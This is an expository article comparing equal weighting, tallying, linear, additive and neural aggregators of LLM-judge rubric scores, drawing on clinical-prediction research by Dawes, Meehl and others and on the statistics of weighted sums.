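# Do equally weighted LLM judge criteria predict human preferences as well as learned reward aggregators?

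## What is being compared

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate a response, usually one from another language model. Developers use LLM judges because human assessment is expensive and older automatic measures, which count the words a response shares with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended questions. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes judges that read one response at a time or several side by side, and that return a score, a ranking or a pick of the best.

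The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to ask for an overall verdict, either one score for the whole response or one winner from a pair. The judge can also be asked to assess stated qualities one by one. Each quality is a criterion, and a set of criteria is a rubric, a term from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions.

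*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) scores each response with ten LLM judges, including ones for truthfulness, clarity, conciseness, harmlessness and creativity. The truthfulness judge gives a score from 0.0 to 4.0. Its prompt defines each band of the scale, caps the score at 0.9 if any core claim is demonstrably false, and instructs it to ignore tone and usefulness, which other judges cover.

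Scores on ten criteria do not determine which of two responses is better unless one response scores higher on all ten. Most uses of a judge require that decision. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) gives two examples: ranking candidate responses to select good training examples, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained to earn a higher reward. The rule that combines the scores into one number is called the aggregator. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats it as a separate component from the judge and from whatever wrote the rubric.

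*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that rubric judges typically give each of the K criteria the weight 1/K. Psychologists have long studied whether equal weighting makes predictions less accurate. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reported that equally weighted predictors beat expert intuition and often did as well as predictors with fitted weights.

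### The aggregators

Write $s_k$ for a response's score on criterion $k$. **Unit weights** average the scores, once all the criteria point the same way and share a scale (the adjusted scores are $z_k$):

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

Dividing by K has no effect on the ranking, so "sum" and "average" are interchangeable here. No labelled examples are necessary.

**Linear weights** let the criteria count unequally:

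$$L = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k$$

The formula leaves open where the weights come from. Fitted weights come from labelled examples. If people rated each response, least squares finds the weights that bring $L$ closest to the ratings. If people chose between two responses A and B, logistic regression finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable, with

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_k w_k (s_k^A - s_k^B)\right)}$$

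Elicited weights go into the same sum, but a person or a language model states them. Yang and colleagues, for example, ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more for a given prompt, then compute weights from the answers without using preference labels. Dawes calls a linear model "proper" only if its weights are fitted, and "improper" if they are equal, intuitive or random.

**Tallying** counts. For a pair of responses it asks only which one is ahead on each criterion:

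$$T(A,B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(s_k^A - s_k^B)$$

A wins if the total is positive, B wins if it is negative, and a total of zero can only be resolved by guessing. A second version scores a single response by counting the criteria on which it reaches a pass mark $t_k$, giving $C=\sum_k \mathbf{1}[s_k \ge t_k]$.

**An additive model** replaces each weight with a curve:

$$G = b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(s_k)$$

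In an additive model, the step from 1 to 2 on truthfulness can matter more than the step from 3 to 4. Sprejer and colleagues fit each criterion's curve as a spline, a smooth line made of five to ten simple pieces, with a penalty that limits how much it bends. An additive model cannot express an interaction, in which the value of one criterion depends on the score for another.

**A neural aggregator** can. The version in the same study has one hidden layer:

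$$N = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 s + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $s$ is the list of scores, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. This flexibility requires more data. With ten criteria, unit weighting has no numbers to estimate and a linear model has eleven. A network with 32 to 128 hidden units, the range Sprejer and colleagues used, has between 385 and 1,537, and their training set held 1,600 examples. Fitted aggregators need cross-validation, meaning a test on cases not used in the fitting, because a flexible model can always look good on the examples it learned from.

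*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses a richer input. Its small network receives the judge's probabilities for each possible answer to nine rubric questions. Some of the network's parameters are specific to individual human raters, so it can learn that one rater is stricter than another.

An end-to-end reward model also produces one number, but it is a network $r_\theta(x,y)$ that reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ directly and learns from preference pairs, with no criterion scores in between. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) makes this distinction between classical reward models and rubric-based scoring. An aggregator works only from the K scores, so no weighting can account for humour if no criterion covers it. When a reward model beats an average of judge scores, the cause may therefore be better weighting or simply more information, and we cannot determine which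 from the result alone.

### One pair, two winners

Suppose a judge scores two responses from 0 to 10 on correctness, clarity and concision.

| | Correctness | Clarity | Concision | Equal weights (sum) | Criteria won | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 | 1 | **7.4** |
| Response B | 6 | 7 | 7 | **20** | **2** | 6.4 |

B wins under both equal weighting and tallying, but A wins if correctness gets somewhat more weight than the other criteria. If correctness gets weight $w$ and the other two criteria split the rest evenly, A's lead is $3w - 2(1-w) = 5w - 2$, which is positive when $w$ is above 0.4, compared with 0.33 under equal weighting.

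The more flexible aggregators could also rank A higher, but for different reasons. An additive model might have curves for clarity and concision that go flat above 5, which would leave A ahead on correctness alone. A neural aggregator might learn that clarity and concision count only when correctness reaches 7.

Changing the pass mark can change which response wins. With a pass mark of 6 on every criterion, B passes three criteria and A passes one. If the pass mark is raised to 8, A wins because it passes one criterion and B passes none.

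Yang and colleagues give a starker example with yes-or-no criteria. A response that gets the capital of France wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher under equal weights than one that correctly names Paris. In another example, a response gets credit three times for a single recommendation because three criteria overlap. Both examples are constructed, so they show that equal weights can fail but not how often.

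### Two meanings of "sign-only"

Unit weights and tallying agree in the table above, and writers sometimes describe both as using only signs. They throw away different things.

Sign-only weights set every weight to +1 or −1, so they keep each criterion's direction and full scores but ignore its relative importance. If all the criteria are coded so that higher is better, sign-only weights are the same as unit weights. Tallying also ignores the size of the score differences and counts only how many criteria each response wins. If A's clarity score rises from 5 to 6.5, A now has the larger sum, 20.5 to 20, but B still wins the tally two to one.

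The confusion is understandable because some definitions combine the two. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2020) defines tallying with weights of −1 or +1 and also codes each cue as −1, 0 or +1, according to which option it favours. The sign of each weight comes from the training data. It matches the sign of the cue's validity, $(R-W)/(R+W)$, where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of right and wrong predictions the cue made. A rubric usually makes this step unnecessary, because the wording of a criterion such as "is the response clear?" already gives the direction.

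Because tallying ignores the size of differences, rescaling one criterion without changing the order of its scores doesn't affect the result, and no single large difference can dominate it, as *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) points out. But a lead of 0.1 then counts as much as a lead of 3, which is a problem if the judge's decimals are mostly noise.

With yes-or-no criteria, tallying and unit weighting give the same result. The difference between two scores on a criterion can only be −1, 0 or 1, so summing the differences is the same as counting how many criteria favor each response and comparing the totals. In designing choice experiments for *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) needed ratings with more than two levels before rules that use the size of differences and rules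 that use only their sign would predict different choices. Only graded scores can therefore provide evidence that separates tallying from unit weighting.

### Why the scores must share a scale

If the judge had marked concision out of 100 in the example, A would have 50 and B 70, and the sums would be 64 and 83. Concision would decide almost everything under weights that are equal on paper. Dawes makes the point about graduate applicants: adding a test score in the hundreds to a grade average between 3 and 4 would be "nonsensical" without standardizing first. Standardizing means subtracting the criterion's mean $\mu_k$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_k$, its typical spread across responses:

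$$z_k = \frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

This requires a sample of responses but no labels. A criterion that counts against a response, such as "contains harmful content", also needs its sign reversed.

Scoring every criterion on the same range does not give the criteria equal influence. If a judge gives nearly every response a 7 or an 8 for clarity but spreads correctness from 2 to 9, differences in the plain sum come mostly from correctness. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures a version of this effect for yes-or-no criteria, using the judge's confidence as a continuous score. The paper defines a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, as the average score of responses that truly satisfy the criterion minus the average score of those that do not. A criterion with stated weight $w_k$ then has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$. With Mistral-7B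 as judge, the reward gain averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria, so criteria with equal stated weights had very different effective weights.

Rescaling every criterion so that the gaps match made the rankings less accurate. On one dataset, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to do the rescaling. This happened partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion. Ordinary standardization runs a similar risk when a judge barely separates responses on a criterion, because it magnifies whatever small differences remain. The experiment defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response truly satisfies, which assumes that the criteria are equally important. The result is therefore about scales and noise, and doesn't show whether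 people value the criteria equally.

### The yardsticks

This literature mainly uses three measures. **Correlation** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the aggregator's predictions rise and fall with the labels along a straight line. Adding a constant to every prediction, or doubling them all, doesn't change it. Dawes defends it by arguing that most social decisions involve choosing the better option and that correlation reflects ranks well.

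**R²** measures the share of the variation in the labels $y_i$ that the predictions $\hat{y}_i$ account for, where $\bar{y}$ is the mean label:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the mean. Unlike correlation, it falls when the scale is wrong. Say people rate three responses 2, 4 and 6, and an aggregator predicts 5, 7 and 9. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, but R² is about −2.4. Fitted aggregators learn the scale of the labels and a plain average does not, so R² gives fitted aggregators an advantage that has nothing to do with weights. When Sprejer and colleagues distorted judges' scores in ways that kept each judge's own ordering intact, the plain average lost up to 40% of its R², but that number alone isn't enough to tell how much the ranking got worse.

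**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of response pairs in which the aggregator ranks the labelled winner higher. Random guessing gives about 50%. This measure most directly tests whether the aggregator predicts which response people prefer. A wrong score scale doesn't affect it, but it doesn't distinguish narrow wins from wide ones.

The comparison needs a rule for ties, especially when scores are counts of yes-or-no verdicts, which often tie. Yang and colleagues give a tie half credit. Fan and colleagues count a group as correctly ranked only if, in every pair with different labels, the better response scores strictly higher, so one tie in such a pair fails the whole group. Under this rule, counts of yes-or-no verdicts ranked 31.4% of groups correctly, compared with 75.3% for continuous scores. A more lenient rule would narrow that gap.

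### Who made the labels

All three yardsticks compare an aggregator with labels, and the labels come from quite different places.

- **Human choices.** People pick the better of two responses. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of e-commerce writing tasks, tests its weights on preference pairs that come from human judgments.
- **Human ratings.** People score responses one at a time. Hashemi and colleagues predict users' satisfaction with a dialogue system on a scale from 1 to 4.
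- **Objective correctness.** The better response is the one with the right answer. JudgeBench, one of the six benchmarks in the study by Yang and colleagues, works this way. Such labels naturally reward aggregators that put weight on correctness, whatever people would have chosen.
- **Labels made by models.** A language model supplies the verdict that the aggregator then tries to predict.

Labels of the last kind are often called human preferences. Sprejer and colleagues use the term in their title, but their labels come from a language model playing 14 personas, from a child to a chief executive, with GPT-4's ratings as an alternative. They acknowledge that this is circular, because language models produce both the scores and the target.

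The results also depend on whose ratings are used as labels. Their additive model reached an R² of 0.575 when each example carried the rating of one randomly drawn persona, 0.625 with GPT-4's ratings, and 0.695 with the average of all 14 personas. The average is easier to predict because averaging removes much of the disagreement between personas. R² values from different studies therefore can't be compared without first checking which people or models the labels came from.

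## What studies of human prediction found

The case for equal weights comes from research on predicting things about people, such as which patients are psychotic, which students will get good grades, and which managers will do well. A typical study had several measurements of each person and compared ways of combining them into one prediction. Psychologists call the predicted outcome the "criterion". Here it is called the "target", to avoid confusion with the criteria in a rubric.

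This research produced three findings that are easy to run together:

- **Formulas beat experts.** A formula predicts better than an expert who combines the same information by intuition.
- **Models of experts beat the experts.** A formula built to imitate one expert's predictions is more accurate than that expert.
- **Equal weights rival fitted ones.** Adding up standardized scores predicts about as well as regression.

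Well over a hundred studies compare formulas with experts, but far fewer compare equal weights with fitted weights, the comparison that matters for choosing an aggregator.

### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in every study. Psychologists had expected experienced clinicians to improve on the formulas. By 1965, Meehl knew of only one example in which clinicians did better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed it.

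In these comparisons, the clinician and the formula had to use the same inputs. The inputs had to be things that could be recorded as numbers, which excluded a clinician's private feeling about a patient. Researchers also cross-validated the regression weights.

The result held up as studies accumulated. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) reviewed 136 studies and found the formula "almost invariably" equal or superior to human judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that the average advantage was modest, at about 10% in accuracy. Formulas were substantially more accurate in only 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

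Hiring and university admissions show a larger gap. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 comparisons from 17 studies. Formulas' predictions correlated 0.44 with job performance, and experts' predictions correlated 0.28. For student grades, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.48. For other academic results, such as finishing a degree, they were nearly equal at 0.47 and 0.46, although the expert figure comes from only 161 students. Many of the formulas used regression weights, which predict better for the people they were fitted to than for new people. After the paper's strictest correction for this, the formulas' lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

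Eight of the 25 comparisons used unit weights, so they had no fitted weights to correct. In all eight, the unit-weighted sum predicted better than the experts, by 0.07 to 0.17. Experts clearly did better in only one of the 25, a 1964 study of 38 students in which faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula reached 0.54.

Dawes argued that experts predict badly because people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cited a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated how severe each case was overall. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but Einhorn's regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. An LLM judge that scores several criteria and also gives an overall verdict has a similar set-up, though whether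 its verdict fails in the same way would need to be tested separately.

### Models of experts, and the random weights that matched them

Suppose a clinician predicts the diagnoses of several hundred patients from their scores on the same 11 tests. A regression of the clinician's predictions on those scores gives weights that describe how the clinician usually uses them. A formula with these weights can then replace the clinician on new patients. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. The idea goes back to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, used linear models to work out what corn judges were looking for.

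Models built to imitate a person's predictions usually predicted better than the person did. In a 1971 study, Wiggins and Kohen asked 80 psychology students at the University of Illinois to predict other students' grades, and the model of each student predicted better than the student did. The same was true of 40 out of 41 students at the University of Oregon, and of 26 out of 29 clinicians whom Goldberg studied.

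In 1971, Dawes explained this result by arguing that a model keeps an expert's sound principles and drops the noise, but a year later he wrote, "I was wrong." Under this explanation, an admissions officer might weigh aptitude and past performance correctly but also be tired, bored or swayed by the last few files. No one had run the obvious test of whether the expert's weights were any better than arbitrary ones.

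An assistant oriented every predictor so that higher values went with higher values of the target, then drew each weight at random from a normal distribution and dropped any minus sign. Each set of weights applied to everyone in the dataset. Across 10,000 sets per dataset, the random models predicted on average about as well as the models of the experts, and in some cases much better. Drawing the weights from a flat distribution made little difference. The models of the experts therefore succeeded mostly because they got the directions right and applied the same weights to everyone. Equal weights predicted better than both the random models and the models of the experts.

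### Dawes's five comparisons

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published these results in 1974, and Dawes summarized them in the 1979 article. The figures below are correlations with the target, and those for judges, models of judges and random weights are averages.

| Target and cases | Inputs | Judges | Models of judges | Random positive weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
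|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis: 861 psychiatric patients, 29 judges | 11 scores from a personality questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | **0.46** | 0.46 |
| First-year grades: 90 Illinois graduate students, 80 Illinois judges | 10, including aptitude tests, college grades, and peer and self-ratings | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades and students, 41 Oregon judges | The same 10 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.57 | 0.69 |
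| Later faculty ratings: 111 Oregon graduate students, admissions committee as judge | 3: admissions test, college grades, selectivity of college | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | **0.48** | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to drawn ellipses | 3: size, eccentricity, greyness | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges and the models of the judges in every row of the table. The table has much less evidence comparing equal weights with fitted weights, because the two rows on grades cover the same 90 students and the ellipse study has no regression result for new cases. That leaves three datasets, and equal weights predicted better than fitted weights in two of them and worse in the third.

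Some of the individual numbers are also uncertain. The admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year.

In the ellipse row, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its three properties in pairs and adding the products, $ij + jk + ik$. Every term in this formula is an interaction, which an additive rule cannot express, but a simple sum of the three properties still correlated 0.97 with the value. An interaction between criteria is therefore not enough reason to expect a neural aggregator to do much better than a sum.

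Correlations can be translated roughly into pairwise accuracy. If the predictions and the target both follow bell curves, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

By this formula, equal weights would pick the student with the better grades in a pair about 70% of the time, and regression about 69%. For the faculty ratings, the figures would be 66% and 62%. A difference that looks large between correlations can amount to a few percentage points of accuracy on pairs.

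### Does sample size explain the pattern?

Regression weights are estimates, so with few people and many predictors they partly reflect chance features of the sample. Dawes's rule of thumb, based on simulations by several researchers, is that regression needs 15 or 20 people per predictor before its weights predict new cases better than unit weights do.

Regression predicted better than equal weights in the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per score, but worse in the grades data, which had nine students per predictor. The faculty ratings are harder to classify because they had 37 students per predictor in all, but the regression weights came from half the sample, or about 18 students per predictor, which is right at the threshold.

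The last two columns of the table show how much the regressions overfitted. In predicting grades, the fitted weights scored 0.09 higher than equal weights on the students used to fit them, but their score fell by 0.12 on other students. For faculty ratings it fell by 0.16, and for the psychiatric patients it did not fall. So small samples explain why regression did poorly on the students, as Dawes had already said in 1972. He added that a sensible analyst would have fitted fewer predictors.

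But sample size can't fully explain why equal weights predicted the patients' diagnoses so much worse than regression did. If equal weights had been close to the best ones, a regression on a large sample would have found nearly equal weights and reached a correlation near 0.34. Its correlation was 0.46, which accounts for 21% of the variation in diagnoses instead of 12%. The 11 scores must have differed a good deal in how useful they were for predicting the diagnoses.

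That is plausible. Each scale of the questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, measures how closely someone's answers resemble those of patients with a particular disorder. Some scales are more helpful than others for telling neurosis from psychosis, but equal weighting counts them all the same. Dawes ended the 1972 paper by asking how weak or redundant a predictor must be before adding it with equal weight makes predictions worse. The same question applies to a long rubric.

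The faculty ratings are weak evidence for either side, because a correlation of 0.38 measured on about 55 people has a standard error of roughly 0.12, which is larger than the gap between equal weights and regression. In the other two comparisons, equal weights predicted about as well as regression in a small sample and clearly worse in a large one. This is weaker support for equal weights than the fame of the 1979 article would suggest.

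### Later tests of tallying and equal weights

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) ran a broader comparison on 20 datasets with an average of 7.7 predictors each. The task was to say which of two items had the higher value on some measure, such as which of two German cities had the larger population. A preference between two responses has the same form. The methods included tallying, which they called "Dawes's rule", and take-the-best, which goes through the predictors from most to least valid and decides using the first one that separates the two items.

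| | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |

Regression lost nine points on new cases and tallying lost four, which left them about even. The labels were facts, such as population figures, rather than people's opinions. The cues had also been reduced to yes or no, and regression did better when they kept their exact values. The tie is therefore stronger evidence about yes-or-no checklists than about graded scores.

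Take-the-best won by two points using only one cue. This is hard to read as support for equal weights, because relying on a single cue is about as unequal as weighting can get. Both take-the-best and equal weighting can do well if most comparisons are easy. When one option is at least as good on every cue, a condition called dominance, all sensible rules choose it. *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (Şimşek, 2013) examined 51 natural datasets and found that dominance and two related patterns were common enough for simple rules to match linear ones and occasionally beat them.

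The closest human parallel to an LLM judge with a rubric comes from hiring. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used records on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, including communication, judgment and leadership, and then given an overall rating. The seven ratings were the psychologists' own opinions, much as an LLM judge's criterion scores are its own. The outcome to be predicted was a supervisor's later rating of the candidate's work.

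Yu and Kuncel extended the random-weight experiment to separate the effect of good weights from the effect of consistent ones. In one simulation, all candidates shared a single set of random positive weights, while in the other, each candidate got a new set. They ran each simulation 10,000 times per sample.

| | Company A (231 people) | Company B, 1980–88 (195 people) | Company B, 1989–99 (421 people) |
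|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One set of random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Regression, same people | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Using the same random weights for every candidate roughly doubled the correlation compared with changing the weights from candidate to candidate. At Company B, all 10,000 sets of consistent random weights predicted better than the experts in both samples. The experts there did about as well as random weights that changed with each candidate.

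Two of these results are hard to reconcile, which suggests an error. In the largest sample, random weights average 0.24 and equal weights 0.22, yet the paper reports that equal weights did better in about 64% of the runs. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with the experts.

Regression appears to beat equal weights in all three samples, but the test used the same people as the fitting. A standard correction, a version of which Kuncel and colleagues used in their meta-analysis, estimates what would happen with new people. For $N$ people, $k$ predictors and a regression correlation of $R$, it first estimates the population value and then the value for a new sample:

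$$\rho^2 = 1-(1-R^2)\frac{N-1}{N-k-1}, \qquad R^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{(N-k-3)\rho^4+\rho^2}{(N-2k-2)\rho^2+k}$$

With seven predictors, this gives fitted weights about 0.14 at Company A, 0.33 in the smaller Company B sample and 0.25 in the larger one. Equal weights, at 0.19, 0.33 and 0.22, would then predict better at Company A, equally well in the smaller Company B sample and worse in the larger one. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, but they suggest that the choice between equal and fitted weights mattered much less here than the choice between either of them and the experts.

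### Objections and replies

One of the critics' complaints about this research was that the studies had used mediocre experts, or had hidden brilliant ones by averaging their results with those of others. Dawes answered with individual results. Only five of Goldberg's 29 clinicians beat the unit-weighted model, and none beat the regression. None of the judges of the Illinois students beat equal weights. In 25 years, nobody had produced the better experts whom critics had in mind.

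In many of the studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, experts had more information than the formula and still did worse. Experts can act on a candidate's rare, disqualifying flaw when a fixed sum can't, and this surely helps in some cases. But Yu and Kuncel suggest that because such flaws are rare and people also see them where they don't exist, the errors outweigh the occasional insight.

The best counterexample to bootstrapping is a 1976 study in which Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios. The officers averaged 74% correct and models of their judgments averaged 72%, with 77% of the officers beating their own models. Goldberg noticed that several ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when he rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat the officers. The ratio of assets to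 liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, better than either the officers or the models.

Goldberg's reply restores support for the claim about models of experts, but the same data supported opposite conclusions depending on how the analyst scaled the inputs. Adding up criterion scores raises the same problem, since judges' scores can also bunch at one end of the scale. The success of a single ratio is another case, like take-the-best, in which one good predictor was enough.

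Remus and Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlation ignores how serious different mistakes are. Turning away a good student may be worse than admitting a weak one, or the reverse. Dawes replied that admissions only require a ranking, and that Remus and Jenicke had not specified how serious each mistake was. The reply works for ranking, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Preferring a response with dangerous medical advice is a more serious error than preferring one that is merely wordy, and an aggregator can correlate well with human preferences while making the more serious error fairly often.

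Equal weights only work if someone has already found relevant predictors and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. In these studies, an expert did that. Dawes agreed that this step was essential, and the trick, according to the 1974 paper, is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". For a rubric, that job falls to whoever writes the criteria. An irrelevant criterion gets as much weight as a vital one, and the studies don't show how well equal weights predict when the criteria are badly chosen.

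### From test scores and outcomes to judge scores and preferences

Most of the targets in this research were outcomes, such as a student's grades or a patient's survival, which don't depend on how an expert combines the evidence. An expert who weighs the evidence inconsistently is therefore making a mistake. A preference is itself an overall judgment, so an aggregator has to reproduce how readers weigh the criteria, even if they care about correctness far more than tone or forgive a long answer when the question is hard. The finding that formulas beat experts has no direct counterpart when the expert's choice is the label. Predicting preferences is more like the first step of bootstrapping, in which a model learns to imitate a judge. Random weights proved good enough to replace the judge's own only at the second step, predicting outcomes.

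A few of the older studies predicted subjective ratings. The Oregon faculty ratings were impressions, averaged over one to 20 professors per student. Dawes also describes a deliberately crude attempt to predict how happy couples said they were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. The difference correlated 0.40 with happiness ratings among 27 people who kept count in Oregon, and 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. These results show that equal weights can predict how people feel, but not whether fitted weights would have done better, because no one compared the two.

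The best-known use of equal weights to settle a question of values also had no recorded preferences to check the weights against. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The top-scoring bullet stopped people more effectively than the existing one and injured them less, and the city council accepted it. But all but eight bullets were plainly inferior to some other bullet, and as Dawes noted, any weighting would have picked one of those eight, so the choice of weights mattered little.

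The inputs also differ. An admissions test and college grades come from different sources, so an error in one need not appear in the other. But when one language model scores every criterion, the same error can affect several scores. According to *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, LLM judges are known to favour responses in certain positions, longer responses, and responses like their own.

If length raises the scores for clarity, helpfulness and thoroughness, adding them up counts the same error three times. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (2025) mentions averaging over several models as one remedy, but this helps only to the extent that the models don't share the bias. The hiring data are somewhat reassuring because a plain sum of each candidate's seven ratings still did fairly well, even though all seven reflected one assessor's opinions.

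The number of labels per predictor may matter most. Dawes's student samples had between nine and 37 people per predictor. Sprejer and colleagues used 1,600 training examples for ten judges, or 160 per judge, far more than regression weights need to become stable. By this ratio, the closest precedent in Dawes's 1979 table is the sample of psychiatric patients, for whom equal weights predicted less accurately than regression weights. A developer with 100 labelled pairs for a new task and a ten-item rubric has only ten pairs per item, close to the ratio for the Illinois students, and has much better reason to add up the scores.

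## Why weights often matter little, and when they matter

Two aggregators can weight the same criteria quite differently and still rank responses in almost the same order. How closely they agree depends on how unequal the weights are and how strongly the criteria correlate, and one formula covers both effects.

### The correlation between two weighted sums

Take $K$ standardized criteria and let $\sigma_{ij}$ be the correlation between criteria $i$ and $j$. One aggregator uses the weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ and another uses $u_1,\dots,u_K$. The covariance of their totals has a term $w_i u_j \sigma_{ij}$ for every pairing of a criterion in one sum with a criterion in the other. In matrix notation, with $\Sigma$ for the table of correlations, these terms add up to $w'\Sigma u$. By the same reasoning the variances of the totals are $w'\Sigma w$ and $u'\Sigma u$. A correlation is a covariance divided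 by both standard deviations, so

$$\rho = \frac{w'\Sigma u}{\sqrt{(w'\Sigma w)(u'\Sigma u)}}$$

Suppose people's true weights for ten criteria are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and an aggregator weights all ten equally. If the criteria are uncorrelated, only the terms that pair a criterion with itself survive:

$$\rho = \frac{1+2+\dots+10}{\sqrt{(1^2+2^2+\dots+10^2)\times 10}} = \frac{55}{\sqrt{3850}} = 0.89$$

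If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, the three quantities become 302.5, 1,705 and 55, and $\rho$ rises to 0.99. A response that does well on one criterion now tends to do well on the others, so moving weight between criteria changes its overall score little.

Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, reduced the comparison with equal weights to two numbers:

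$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{1}{1+v^2(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{K\bar r}{1+(K-1)\bar r}$$

Here $v$ is the standard deviation of the true weights divided by their mean (0.52 for the weights 1 to 10), and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between criteria. Test designers use $\alpha$ to gauge how consistently a set of questions measures one thing. $\alpha$ approaches 1 as the number of criteria grows or as they become more strongly correlated. The formula is exact when every pair of criteria has the same correlation.

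### How many pairs change order

A correlation of 0.89 sounds high, but an aggregator's job is to rank. If the two totals jointly follow a bell curve, the share of random pairs that the two aggregators put in opposite orders is

$$\frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}$$

To see why, treat the gap between two responses as an arrow pointing in a random direction on a plane. Each aggregator measures how far the arrow reaches along its own axis, and the angle between the axes is $\theta = \arccos(\rho)$. The aggregators disagree about the winner only when the arrow falls in one of two wedges, each of angle $\theta$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$. For the weights 1 to 10 against equal weights, this gives:

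| Correlation between every pair of criteria | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 3% |

Changing the order of 15% of pairs lowers accuracy by much less than 15 points, because most of the reversed pairs are near-ties, where even the best weights do little better than chance. If the best possible weighted sum correlates $R$ with people's ratings, a sum that correlates $\rho$ with the best one correlates $R\rho$ with the ratings, an identity that Rozeboom also relies on. If $R$ is 0.7, the best weights pick the preferred response in about 74.7% of pairs. Equal weights pick it in 71.3% if the criteria are uncorrelated and in 74.3% if every pair of criteria correlates 0.5.

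For the same reason, equal weights do more damage when the responses are closely matched. Let $d$ be the true gap between two responses, in standard deviations of such gaps. The chance that equal weights reverse the pair is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\rho\, d}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

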